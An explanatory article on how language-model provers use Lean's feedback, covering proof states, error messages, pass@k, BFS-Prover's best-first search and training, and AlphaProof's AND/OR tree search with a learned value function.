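# How language-model provers use Lean feedback: whole-proof sampling and stepwise tree search

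## What Lean reports back to a prover

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In a language-model prover, a language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. Programs have proved theorems since the 1950s, but the early ones worked through symbolic rules and faced what *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes as a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A language model narrows the choice by proposing plausible steps, but these may be wrong, and Lean's check provides the guarantee that they are right. When a proof fails, Lean can also report where it failed, why, and what remained to be proved at that point. Provers differ widely in how often they call Lean and how much of this output they use.

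### Statements, tactics and proof states

A Lean statement names each variable and specifies what kind of thing it is (a real number, say, or a group), lists every hypothesis and gives the conclusion. Lean represents the statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number where the program needs one.

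People usually build such objects piece by piece with commands called tactics, rather than writing them by hand. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic acts on a proof state, which is an ordered list of goals. Each goal consists of something to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic either fails or succeeds, and if it succeeds it leaves a possibly empty list of new subgoals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Most tactics affect only the first goal, called the main goal.

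Tactics vary widely in strength. `exact` only supplies a fact that matches the goal, and `rw` replaces one side of an equation with the other. `linarith` runs a small search for a proof from linear equations and inequalities, so a single line of Lean can carry out a whole calculation.

When a state has several goals, a prover can usually work on each separately, but sometimes the goals share an undetermined value. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 with m undecided. Choosing m = 7 makes the first goal true but the second false. The paper's software detects such links and splits a state only where the goals are independent.

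Proofs also draw on Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, which held more than 107,000 definitions and 220,000 proofs in 2025, according to Kripner and colleagues. Lean rejects a proof that cites a Mathlib result under the wrong name, just as it rejects a proof with a wrong idea. Names and tactics change between versions, so each benchmark run uses a fixed version of Lean and Mathlib.

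### The kernel and the software around it

Two parts of Lean matter for a prover. The elaborator translates source code into a much simpler core language, running tactics along the way, and the kernel checks the result. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel is a small type checker written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself so that they can be checked against each other. Tactics can be as complex as needed because the kernel must still accept whatever they build, so a bug in a tactic should at worst cause a confusing error message.

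Nearly all the information a prover can get about a failure comes from the elaborator. It logs errors, warnings and other messages, and it stores the proof state at each point in a side table, which a code editor can use to display the state. The kernel returns little more than a yes or no, but whether a proof is accepted depends on that answer. A tool that reads only the elaborator's log can therefore accept a false proof. Kripner and colleagues discovered that the REPL described below had let some false proofs through because it skipped the kernel check at one time.

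### The kinds of feedback

A prover can compile a whole file and read the log. It can use a REPL (read–eval–print loop), a programming interface that runs a fragment or a single tactic and returns the resulting goals. Or it can query the language server, the program that normally feeds a code editor, for the goals at a chosen line and column. Through these channels Lean returns five kinds of information:

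- A verdict on a complete proof, accept or reject. A file can compile and still not count, because it contains a placeholder, changes the statement or adds an assumption, so careful evaluations run a separate validator that compares the finished proof with the original statement.
- Error messages, each with a position and a text. The cause may be an unknown name, an argument of the wrong type, a tactic that found no proof or a block that ended with goals unsolved. One file can produce several errors at once.
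- The open goals at a given point, with the hypotheses available for each. Lean can return these when nothing has gone wrong, and stepwise provers depend on them.
- Success on a sketch. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal for the time being and triggers only a warning. A file that compiles apart from such warnings has a structure that checks, and a tool can list the goal at each placeholder.
- A timeout, when Lean has not finished within the limit.

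A timeout gives the prover the least information, because the step may be wrong or may be correct but slow to check. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness (the tools and control loop around a model) built at Meta and also called h1. After an ordinary error, the harness keeps the model's edit and passes on the errors and open goals. By default, a check times out after 600 seconds for a fragment or 1,200 for the working file. The harness then restarts Lean, undoes the edit if one caused the timeout, and tells the model only that time ran out.

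Many errors have little to do with mathematics. When Moalla and colleagues reran AxProverBase, a minimal proving agent that regenerates a complete proof in each round, 42.2% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, before Lean reached the argument.

### A worked example

Suppose that a and b are real numbers with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, and that the goal is a² − b² = 3. The claim is true, since a² − b² is the product of a + b and a − b. A model might try to find a and b and substitute:

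```lean
theorem diff_squares (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3 := by
  have ha : a = 2 := by linarith
  have hb : b = 2 := by linarith
  rw [ha, hb]
  norm_num
```

The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim and creates a separate goal for it, as *Tactics* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains. The first claim, a = 2, is correct. `linarith` proves it by adding the two hypotheses to get 2a = 4, and Lean records no error. The second claim, b = 2, is false because b is 1, so `linarith` fails and Lean attaches an error to that tactic on the fourth line of the file.

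The open goal was then b = 2, and the available hypotheses were the two original equations and the newly proved a = 2. Lean may print this state a little differently, because `linarith` splits an equation into two inequalities and tries to refute the negation of each, and the message can show the half it could not settle. The original goal, a² − b² = 3, also remained to be proved. Lean rejects the file as a whole, but the theorem's statement and the line that proves a = 2 are still valid, and a prover can keep both.

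The error means only that `linarith` found no proof of b = 2, not that the claim is false. `linarith` would also have failed to prove a² − b² = 3 directly, although that claim is true, because the squares put it beyond linear arithmetic. The message therefore does not show whether a failed step needs a better tactic or a different claim. In this case the printed hypotheses are enough to decide, since a = 2 and a + b = 3 give b = 1.

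Lean can continue past the first error. According to the Lean documentation for *Lean.Elab.Tactic.Basic*, an error-recovery setting lets some tactics admit a part they could not prove and carry on. If Lean continues here with b = 2 taken as given, the fifth line substitutes both values and turns the goal into 2² − 2² = 3. The last line, `norm_num`, evaluates the arithmetic and fails because the left side is 0. The log then holds two errors, but the second results from the first, so a model that tried to repair the last line would be working in the wrong place.

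A sketch can pass Lean's check even when one of its lemmas is false. Suppose the model replaces the failed proof of b = 2 with `sorry` and the last two lines of the file with `linarith`. Lean now reports no error, only a warning about the placeholder, because the hypotheses a = 2, b = 2 and a + b = 3 contradict one another and any goal follows from a contradiction. A sketch that checks shows that the theorem follows from its lemmas, but the prover still has to find out whether the lemmas are true. The original script would have passed if the model had written b = 1 from the start.

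### When a prover consults Lean

The oldest division among provers is based on when Lean first checks their work. In whole-proof generation, the model writes a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. In stepwise search, the model proposes one tactic or a short fragment, Lean runs it and returns the new proof state, and the model proposes the next step from that state. Kripner and colleagues call the first black-box and the second white-box.

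In stepwise search, a prover looks for a proof by exploring a graph. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), a software library for such provers, represents each proof state as a node and each tactic as an edge. A tactic that fails leaves the state unchanged, and a proof is any path from the theorem to a state with no goals left. A search program chooses which state to extend next and can return to an earlier one when it stops making progress. In the worked example, Lean would reject the step to b = 2 before the model wrote anything that relied on it.

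A model that writes a whole proof doesn't see Lean's intermediate states and has to work them out itself. For instance, it must predict exactly what a goal will look like after a substitution in order to choose a tactic that closes it. Kripner and colleagues argue that this makes each step harder to generate and calls for a stronger model. It also ties the model to one version of Lean, since an upgrade can change the state a tactic produces. But each attempt needs only one call to Lean and no search program, and the method benefits directly when language models get better at long reasoning. Kripner and colleagues conceded in 2025 that whole-proof methods had gained from such progress while tree search had improved comparatively little. In an experiment they present as preliminary, they found some evidence that showing the model the intermediate states helps in some settings.

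The two definitions don't specify what happens after a failure. A system that generates whole proofs can discard a rejected proof and sample another, using only one bit of Lean's report, whether the proof passed. It can also return the error messages to the model and ask for a revision, in a repair loop. Other systems write a sketch first and then send Lean the lemmas one at a time. In h1, the model works on a file and Lean compiles it after every edit, so neither of the older labels fits well.

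### What counts as an attempt

Researchers usually report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts passes. The measure suits formal proof because Lean picks out the successful attempt and nobody has to read the others. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.1% and its pass@1024 is about 64%. Scores at different k are therefore not comparable, and a large k can make a weak model look strong.

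Scores at the same k can also involve very different amounts of work. A simple whole-proof generator writes one proof per attempt, and Lean checks it once. Moalla and colleagues point out that on PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, one attempt allows Goedel-Architect up to 16 revisions of its proof plan and AxProverBase 50 rounds with Lean, yet both systems' developers report pass@1. Each of h1's attempts also counts as one, although its longest accepted attempt went through 1,123 rounds in which a model summarised the work so far and started afresh, and some attempts ran for as long as 95 hours.

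Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, measured this effect on its own prover. *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports tests that held k at eight attempts per problem while raising the limit on tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt. The model solved 44 PutnamBench problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with one million, and 587 with four million. Cost per problem is a better basis for comparison where developers publish it, but older papers seldom did.

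### Training on the verdict

Developers also use Lean's verdict to train provers. In expert iteration, the current model attempts a large set of problems, Lean filters the results, and the developers retrain the model on the accepted proofs and repeat the process. The open-source Goedel-Prover models were trained this way. Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward, 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, and adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. This reward needs no human grader, but it carries little information. The proof in the worked example earns 0, as gibberish would, although its first step is correct. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to expert iteration, or to forms of reinforcement learning that compare several attempts at one problem, because every attempt gets the same score. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the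 model read Lean's messages during an attempt. In one of the two environments that Mistral AI used to train Leanstral 1.5, the model submits a proof, receives the compiler's feedback and revises until the proof compiles or the budget runs out.

### The benchmarks and their state in late 2026

Three sets of problems recur in the literature. The oldest, miniF2F, has 488 problems that range from elementary exercises to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Mistral AI reported in July 2026 that Leanstral 1.5, a free model with six billion active parameters, solved every problem in miniF2F's validation and test sets. Moalla and colleagues leave miniF2F out of their evaluation because, they say, modern models essentially saturate it.

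The Lean version of PutnamBench now contains 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In June 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the best score on the public leaderboard, 7.2%, with 1,024 attempts per problem. By October 2026, h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 670 problems with a single run each and the last two with extra attempts, so systems now differ on the benchmark mainly in how much they spend.

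FATE is a series of abstract algebra benchmarks. FATE-H contains graduate problems, and FATE-X contains problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Leanstral 1.5 set records on both in July 2026, with 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. Three months later, Moalla and colleagues reported that h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 90 of the 100 problems on FATE-X, which leaves much less room for improvement on that benchmark.

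Most published scores for the provers of 2024 and 2025 come from miniF2F and PutnamBench, and date from a time when a gain of a few points on either benchmark was notable. The scores are still useful for comparing designs from that period, but they are badly out of date as a measure of what language models can prove with Lean today.

The newest scores are also in doubt because solutions to old competition problems are public and may have been in the training data. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this helps the frontier models they tested. Their best evidence against pure memorization comes from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that model, h1 proved all six problems, though six is a small sample.

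## BFS-Prover: one tactic at a time

The simplest form of stepwise search is best-first search, in which the program always extends the most promising proof state it has found so far. OpenAI's GPT-f used it in 2020 for Metamath, an older proof language in which every step substitutes terms into a known theorem. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes how the system kept a queue of open goals and sampled 32 candidate steps for whichever goal it had reached by the most probable route. GPT-f proved 56% of a held-out set of theorems, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to Lean and olympiad problems in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. Their 774-million-parameter model, trained by expert iteration, solved 36.6% of miniF2F's test problems within 64 attempts.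 They thought its main weakness was that it couldn't chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

The language model has to supply candidate tactics because a program can't list every possible tactic the way it can list every legal move in chess. Many tactics contain a mathematical term that has to be invented. In an example from OpenAI's account of its 2022 prover, the goal is to find a number whose square equals an expression in n. The model's first tactic supplies n + 1, and the remaining tactics only check the algebra.

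### The search loop

BFS-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in February 2025, keeps this design almost unchanged. The system in *BFS-Prover* (2025) reaches Lean through a Python interface called LeanDojo, and one search runs as follows:

1. The program puts the theorem's initial proof state in a queue.
2. It takes out the state with the highest score and gives it to the model.
3. The model samples a few tactics for that state (two, in the main test).
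4. Lean runs each tactic. A tactic that fails produces an error message, which the program stores for training. A tactic that leaves no goals completes the proof. Any other tactic produces a new proof state, which the program scores and adds to the queue.
5. The program returns to step 2 until it has a proof or reaches its limit, which was 600 expanded states in the main test.

During the search itself, the program makes no use of the error text, only of the fact that a tactic failed.

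### Scoring a proof state

The score depends on how probable the model considered each tactic on the way to a state. If L tactics t₁, …, t_L lead from the theorem to the state, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to tactic tᵢ when it proposed it, then

score = [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)] / L^α.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each added tactic lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. With α = 0 the formula is just that sum, which GPT-f used to order its queue. Polu and Sutskever noticed that this ordering made the search tend towards breadth-first exploration, which tries all the shallow states before the deep ones. This is most harmful when the proof is long.

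Dividing by a power of the length reduces the penalty. Suppose one state is reached from the theorem by a single tactic with probability 0.3, and another by four tactics with probability 0.7 each. The sums of their log-probabilities are −1.20 and −1.43, so with α = 0 the program extends the shallow state, even though each tactic leading to the deep one was much more probable. With α = 0.5 the deep state's score becomes −0.71, and the program extends it instead. ByteDance's researchers used α = 0 to gather training data and α = 0.5 in their tests.

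The formula doesn't measure how close a state is to a finished proof. Lean removes the tactics that fail, and otherwise the search order depends only on the model's confidence.

### Training on accepted and rejected tactics

ByteDance trained the model by expert iteration, but added a step at the start of each round to remove problems that had become easy. The program first runs a beam search, which follows the model's most probable tactics instead of sampling at random. It removes the problems this search solves, because their proofs would mostly teach the model what it already does. The program then runs its ordinary search on the rest. From each proof it finds, it saves every proof state along with the tactic that worked there, and the researchers retrain the model on those pairs.

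A successful search also leaves behind many tactics that Lean rejected. BFS-Prover uses them in direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that works on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not. The preferred output here is a tactic w on the finished proof's path, and the other is a tactic l that failed in the same state. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

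where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as w becomes more probable relative to l than it was in the frozen copy.

Preference training raised the miniF2F score from 70.38% to 70.83%, a difference of about one problem in a test set of 244. The small gain is perhaps to be expected, because Lean already discards a rejected tactic after one sample. A model that avoids such tactics saves some work but rarely finds a proof it would otherwise have missed. Tactics that Lean accepts but that don't lead to a proof waste more of the search, and the preference pairs don't include them.

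### The result and the claim about value functions

BFS-Prover reached 70.83% by running up to 2,048 searches per problem, each expanding up to 600 states with two tactics per state, for a maximum of about 2.5 million tactics per problem. The paper's headline figure of 72.95% (178 of the 244 problems) includes every problem solved under any of several search settings, so it does not correspond to a single budget.

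These were good results for early 2025. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, September 2025) reports scores of 65.9% and 68.4% for two earlier stepwise provers, with limits of about 4.9 million and 1.9 million tactics per problem.

ByteDance's researchers concluded that a stepwise prover could compete without a value function, a learned estimate of how promising a proof state is. OpenAI had reached a different view with GPT-f. In later rounds of training, it replaced the summed log-probabilities with a value function, and the larger model's score rose to 47.2%, compared with 43.2% for a version that was only retrained on new proofs. Polu and Sutskever observed that the value function also made the search less breadth-first. Length normalisation addresses the same breadth-first tendency with one constant and no extra training.

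The 2022 results give BFS-Prover's claim some support. When Polu and colleagues switched from summed log-probabilities to a learned estimate of the remaining proof's length, the share of theorems proved in one attempt rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on Lean's mathematical library, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on miniF2F's validation problems. The comparison is imperfect because the second model had also trained on additional proofs, and it had learned to estimate length from library theorems rather than competition problems. Still, BFS-Prover's claim is based on miniF2F. The evidence shows that a well-trained model with a large budget could do without a value function on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that adding one wouldn't have helped. Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof, does use one.

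### BFS-Prover-V2

Xin and colleagues trained the second version of the system on about three million formal statements and ran roughly ten million tree searches in each round of expert iteration. They were trying to overcome a plateau in which a model trained on its own proofs stops improving after some rounds.

Their first remedy filters individual tactics rather than whole problems. For each tactic in a successful proof, the program checks its probability under the current model. The most probable tactics are routine, and the model learns little from them. The least probable ones turned out to be seldom brilliant, and often applied a powerful tactic with many unnecessary arguments to a simple goal. The researchers discarded both extremes and trained on the rest.

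The second remedy is a periodic restart. When scores level off, the current prover solves all its past problems again, often finding shorter proofs. The researchers filter these proofs more strictly than usual and use them to train a fresh copy of the general base model. The new prover scores lower at first, but passes the old peak after more rounds of expert iteration. They attribute this to a wider variety of tactics, since the old model had come to rely on a few. The seven-billion-parameter model reached 82.4% on miniF2F, compared with 73.0% for the first version at the same size. Both scores pool results from multiple runs. The training set had also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either remedy. A version with 32 billion parameters reached 86.1%.

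Xin and colleagues also raised the length factor in the search to 2.0. If this is the same exponent as in the first version, the search now favors depth instead of penalizing it. When all tactics are equally probable, a longer path scores higher than a shorter one, so the search tends to keep extending the path it is on.

The largest test-time change in BFS-Prover-V2 was a planner. Stepwise provers had trouble with lemmas that need their own proof. *MPS-Prover* (2025), a paper on another stepwise system, notes that such a prover can't easily pause the main proof, prove the lemma separately and then resume. In BFS-Prover-V2, the planner is a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the theorem and proposes a list of intermediate claims. Several copies of the prover then search for a proof of the first claim. As soon as one copy succeeds, the others stop, and the claim becomes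 a hypothesis for everything that follows. If they all fail within the budget, the planner receives the theorem again, with the claims proved so far, and writes a revised plan.

One problem from the 1969 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns a sum of shifted cosines. With the original plan, the prover got stuck on the claim that the sum is a single sinusoid and had no proof after 7,200 attempts. After the planner broke that claim into three smaller ones, the system finished the whole proof in 800 attempts.

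With the planner, the miniF2F score rose from 86.1% to 95.1%, a gain of 22 problems. Part of that gain must come from mathematics that Gemini had learned and the stepwise prover hadn't. The larger model scored 41.4% without the planner on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

Xin and colleagues also argue that seeing the proof state after every step leads to shorter proofs. In their most striking example, BFS-Prover-V2 solved a problem with a single call to `simp`, Lean's general simplifier, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a whole-proof model, wrote more than 2,000 lines. But a one-tactic proof has no intermediate state, so the difference probably reflects what the two models had learned to write. The researchers concede that stepwise proofs are harder for people to read.

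### The argument for checking every step

Stepwise checking seems attractive because one wrong step makes a whole proof fail. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A whole proof is then correct with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. On average, the model needs around 87 attempts, or some 1,735 steps, to produce one correct proof.

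Now suppose that a checker catches every wrong step at once and the model tries again from the same place. Each correct step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the proof costs 25 generated steps. In general, with n steps and probability p, whole proofs cost n/pⁿ steps per success and checked steps cost n/p. The gap narrows quickly as the model improves:

| Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Steps generated per success, whole proofs | Steps generated per success, every error caught |
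|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 1,735 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 165 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 56 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 24 | 20 |

A theoretical result supports this. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even in very simple settings, an intractable problem can become tractable with access to a checker that decides whether an unfinished text still has an acceptable completion.

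### Where the argument fails

Lean can check that a tactic applies to a state, but not whether the resulting state has a proof, let alone one the model can find. In the example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, the tactic `clear hdiff` deletes the second equation from the hypotheses. Lean accepts the tactic and returns a new state, but the goal, a² − b² = 3, no longer follows from the remaining hypotheses, so no sequence of tactics from that state can prove it.

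The prover needs many more steps if Lean accepts some wrong ones. Suppose Lean rejects half of the model's wrong steps and accepts the other half, each of which ruins the proof. A sampled step is then right with probability 0.8, rejected with probability 0.1, and accepted but fatal with probability 0.1. If the prover never backtracks and can detect a ruined proof only after 20 accepted steps, a run succeeds with probability (0.8/0.9)²⁰, or 9.5%, and the prover generates about 234 steps per success instead of 25. If Lean rejected none of the wrong steps, the prover would generate 1,735 steps per success, the same as for whole proofs.

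Best-first search can recover from a bad state by returning to an earlier one, but the score may keep it searching from the bad state. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, found that sampling many tactics per state can trap a search below one high-scoring state, while sampling few can miss the right tactic. Their prover samples many tactics at first and fewer as the proof gets deeper. They also report that sampling many tactics produces valid hypotheses that contribute nothing to the proof.

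A prover can fail this way even after finding the right idea. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure by AutoRocq, an agent for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. AutoRocq had to show that an array element lay within certain bounds, and it correctly split the problem into two cases. In the second case, a hypothesis already stated the bounds, but under a defined name. AutoRocq looked up the definition but didn't apply it, then used the rest of its budget on rewriting the element's address and similar steps that took it further from the goal.

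The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful, especially for a model that reasons before it writes. Such a model may choose a plan, test it on a small case and correct a slip before writing any Lean code. Its steps then tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether the plan is sound. In the extreme case, a proof is entirely right 80% of the time and entirely wrong otherwise. Each step is still right with probability 0.8, but whole-proof sampling now needs an average of 25 generated steps per success, the same as perfect stepwise checking. Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes, so we can't tell from a model's error rate per step alone which method needs fewer generated steps.

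Repeated tries at one step aren't independent either. The figure of 1.25 tries holds only if every new sample has the same chance of being right, but a model that lacks the necessary idea will keep failing. For example, BFS-Prover-V2 made 7,200 attempts on the cosine problem without success, and a different plan then helped.

Afonso and colleagues tested how step size affects their agent, ProofCoder, on verification problems in Rocq. It solved about as many problems when it had to submit one tactic at a time as when it could submit a whole proof. When it could not write out its reasoning between actions, it solved fewer problems and backtracked four to six times as often. Both the one-tactic and whole-proof versions could read the proof state after a failure, so the experiment is weak evidence about whole-proof models that are told only whether a proof passed. But it suggests that once a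 model can read the checker's reports and reason about them, the size of each submission matters less than the 20-step calculation implies.

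## AlphaProof: tree search with a learned value function

BFS-Prover orders its search by the probability its model assigned to the tactics so far. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, also estimates how much of the proof is left. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues adapted it from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network takes a Lean proof state as input. Its policy proposes tactics, and its value function estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A tree search uses both to decide which state to work on next.

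### Proofs as AND/OR trees

A prover may have several tactics to choose from at a given goal, and it needs only one that leads to a proof. But a tactic can create several new goals, and the prover has to prove all of them. For instance, induction on k is one way to show that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k, and it leaves a base case and an induction step that must both be proved. Computer scientists call this structure an AND/OR tree. A goal is an OR node because one successful tactic is enough, and a set of goals that must all be proved is an AND node.

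AlphaProof gives each independent goal its own proof state by temporarily closing the others with a private placeholder. A proof of one goal then stays valid even if attempts at the others fail. Suppose a tactic creates two goals, and a single attempt at either succeeds one time in ten. Proving both in the same attempt takes 100 attempts on average, while proving them separately takes ten for each, or 20 in all.

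Researchers at Meta had built a prover on this structure three years earlier. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes it and cites Holophrasm, a 2016 prover that searched an AND/OR tree in a simpler way. In each round, Meta's prover picks a tactic for the theorem, then one for every goal that tactic creates, and so on down to goals it hasn't yet explored, producing the outline of a whole proof. AlphaProof follows a single path per round and picks one goal wherever a tactic has created several. Lample and colleagues had argued against picking one goal at a time because the search can overlook a goal that seems easy but has no proof. Their system proved 41.0% of miniF2F's test problems within 64 attempts, about four percentage points more than OpenAI's prover of the same year.

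### What the value function predicts

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic creates several goals, AlphaProof passes back the lowest of their values, which belongs to the goal with the longest remaining proof. For example, if a tactic creates one goal that needs three more tactics and another that needs eight, the value after the tactic is −8 and the value before it is −9.

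Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding the goals' values would be more natural, which would give −11 after the tactic. They chose the minimum because it favors tactics that split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. For example, if the rest of the proof takes 12 tactics, the minimum is −6 for an even split and −10 for a split into two and ten, while the sum is −12 for both.

In HyperTree Proof Search, a goal's value is instead the estimated probability that the prover can prove it. The program multiplies the values of the goals a tactic creates, so two goals with values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. Multiplying treats the goals' chances of being proved as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity.

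The two systems also train their value functions on different data. AlphaProof uses only completed proofs. For each state in a proof, the network learns to predict how many tactics remained on the longest branch. The training program discards failed searches, so no state in the training data is labelled as hopeless. If a tactic deletes a hypothesis that the proof needs, as `clear hdiff` did in the earlier example, the value function still estimates a proof length for the resulting state, although no proof exists. The search can partly correct such mistakes because each tactic adds one to the count as values pass back up the tree, so a branch that gets longer without getting closer to a proof gets a steadily worse value.

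Lample and colleagues also trained their value function on failures. The target was 1 for a proved goal, 0 for a goal where every sampled tactic had failed, and the search's estimate for goals in between. Removing the value function lowered the share of Metamath validation theorems proved within eight attempts from 68.6% to 64.8%. On Equations, a simpler system they had built for proving identities, the score fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. Training with a target of 0 for every goal the search had left unproved gave a score of 63.1% on Equations, worse than having no value function. Labels for failures are hard to get right because an unfinished search is poor evidence that a goal has no proof. These experiments support learned values more directly than anything published about AlphaProof, but Lample and colleagues didn't run them in Lean.

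### How the search chooses a tactic

AlphaProof searches by running many simulations. In each one, the program walks from the theorem down to a state it hasn't expanded and samples six tactics there. Lean runs the tactics, and the program drops any that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. The network estimates the value of the state just expanded, and the program passes that value back up the path.

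On the way down, the program picks the tactic with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · P(a | s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

The first term favors tactics that seem to lead to short proofs, and the second favors tactics the program has seldom tried. The symbols have these meanings, with the constants that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement:

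- s is the current state, a is a tactic available there, and b runs over all the tactics available there.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a at s, and N(s) is the number of visits to s.
- V(s, a) is minus the estimated number of tactics left, counting a itself.
- Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1), with γ = 0.99. A tactic that finishes the proof has Q = 1, and Q falls by 1% for each further tactic needed.
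- P(a | s) is the prior, the policy's probability for a raised to the power 1/200.
- c(s) = 0.001 + log((N(s) + 3201)/3200), which gives the second term more weight as visits to s accumulate.

Suppose the program has visited a state 100 times and can choose between two tactics. The priors below are scaled to add up to 1, as *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does in an open prover modelled on AlphaProof.

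| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Prior P | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Earlier visits N | 98 | 2 |
| Estimated tactics left | 6 | 10 |
| Q | 0.9510 | 0.9135 |
| Second term | 0.0016 | 0.0531 |
| Score | 0.9526 | 0.9666 |

Although A seems to lead to a shorter proof, the program chooses B because it has hardly tried B. If B's estimate is still ten tactics after two more visits, the program goes back to A.

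The program chooses B here because the power of 1/200 makes the priors almost equal, even though the policy gave A twelve times the probability of B. Without that power, B's prior would have been 0.08 after the same scaling, and the program would have stayed with A. So the policy mainly affects which tactics enter the tree, and the value estimates and visit counts mostly determine which of them the search explores.

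For a tactic it has never tried, the program takes the network's estimate of the number of tactics left from the current state and adds 32. Because of this penalty, it tends to follow up tactics it has already tried before turning to a new one. The program can also sample more tactics at a state s that it keeps returning to, when n ≤ 0.01 · N(s)^0.6. Here n is the number of times it has already sampled there, and N(s) is the number of visits to the state. A second batch of six therefore comes only after about 2,150 visits, so in a search of 4,000 simulations, few states other than the theorem itself will get one.

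When a tactic creates several goals, the program reverses the preference by replacing Q with 1 − Q, so it tends to work on the unproved goal that looks hardest. This can save effort, because proofs of the easier goals are useless if the hardest one can't be proved.

AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a tactic, because it has no opponent and can return to any earlier state. AlphaZero had to commit to a move and then search again from the new position.

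### Training on 80 million problems

A prover needs a large supply of different theorems to train on, whereas a chess program can generate its own experience from a single starting position. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about one million problems into around 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, single translation attempts were correct for 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems, and for only a third of the combinatorics problems in that sample.

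A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, however, and AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. The network had first learned from code and mathematical text and then from about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics in Mathlib. The main reinforcement learning then repeated the following cycle:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. To disprove a statement, AlphaProof proves its negation.
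2. The scheduler sets a search budget, which starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure on that statement, up to 16,000.
3. AlphaProof searches until Lean verifies a proof or disproof, or until the budget runs out.
4. If the search succeeds, the training program stores the states and tactics of the finished proof. The policy learns to predict the tactic, and the value function learns the number of tactics that remained.
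5. The scheduler updates its record. It strongly prefers statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves some of the time. It seldom returns to those AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row, and never to those it has disproved.

AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them because many of the 80 million are false. If it only tried to prove them, the false ones would use up search time and produce no training data. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the collection.

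AlphaProof learns from the tactics in finished proofs, whereas AlphaZero trained its policy on the moves its search had visited most often. Training on finished proofs worked better in 2022 experiments by Lample and colleagues. Their prover reached 68.6% on their Metamath validation set when trained only on the shortest proof found for each theorem, compared with 51.6% when trained on frequently visited tactics.

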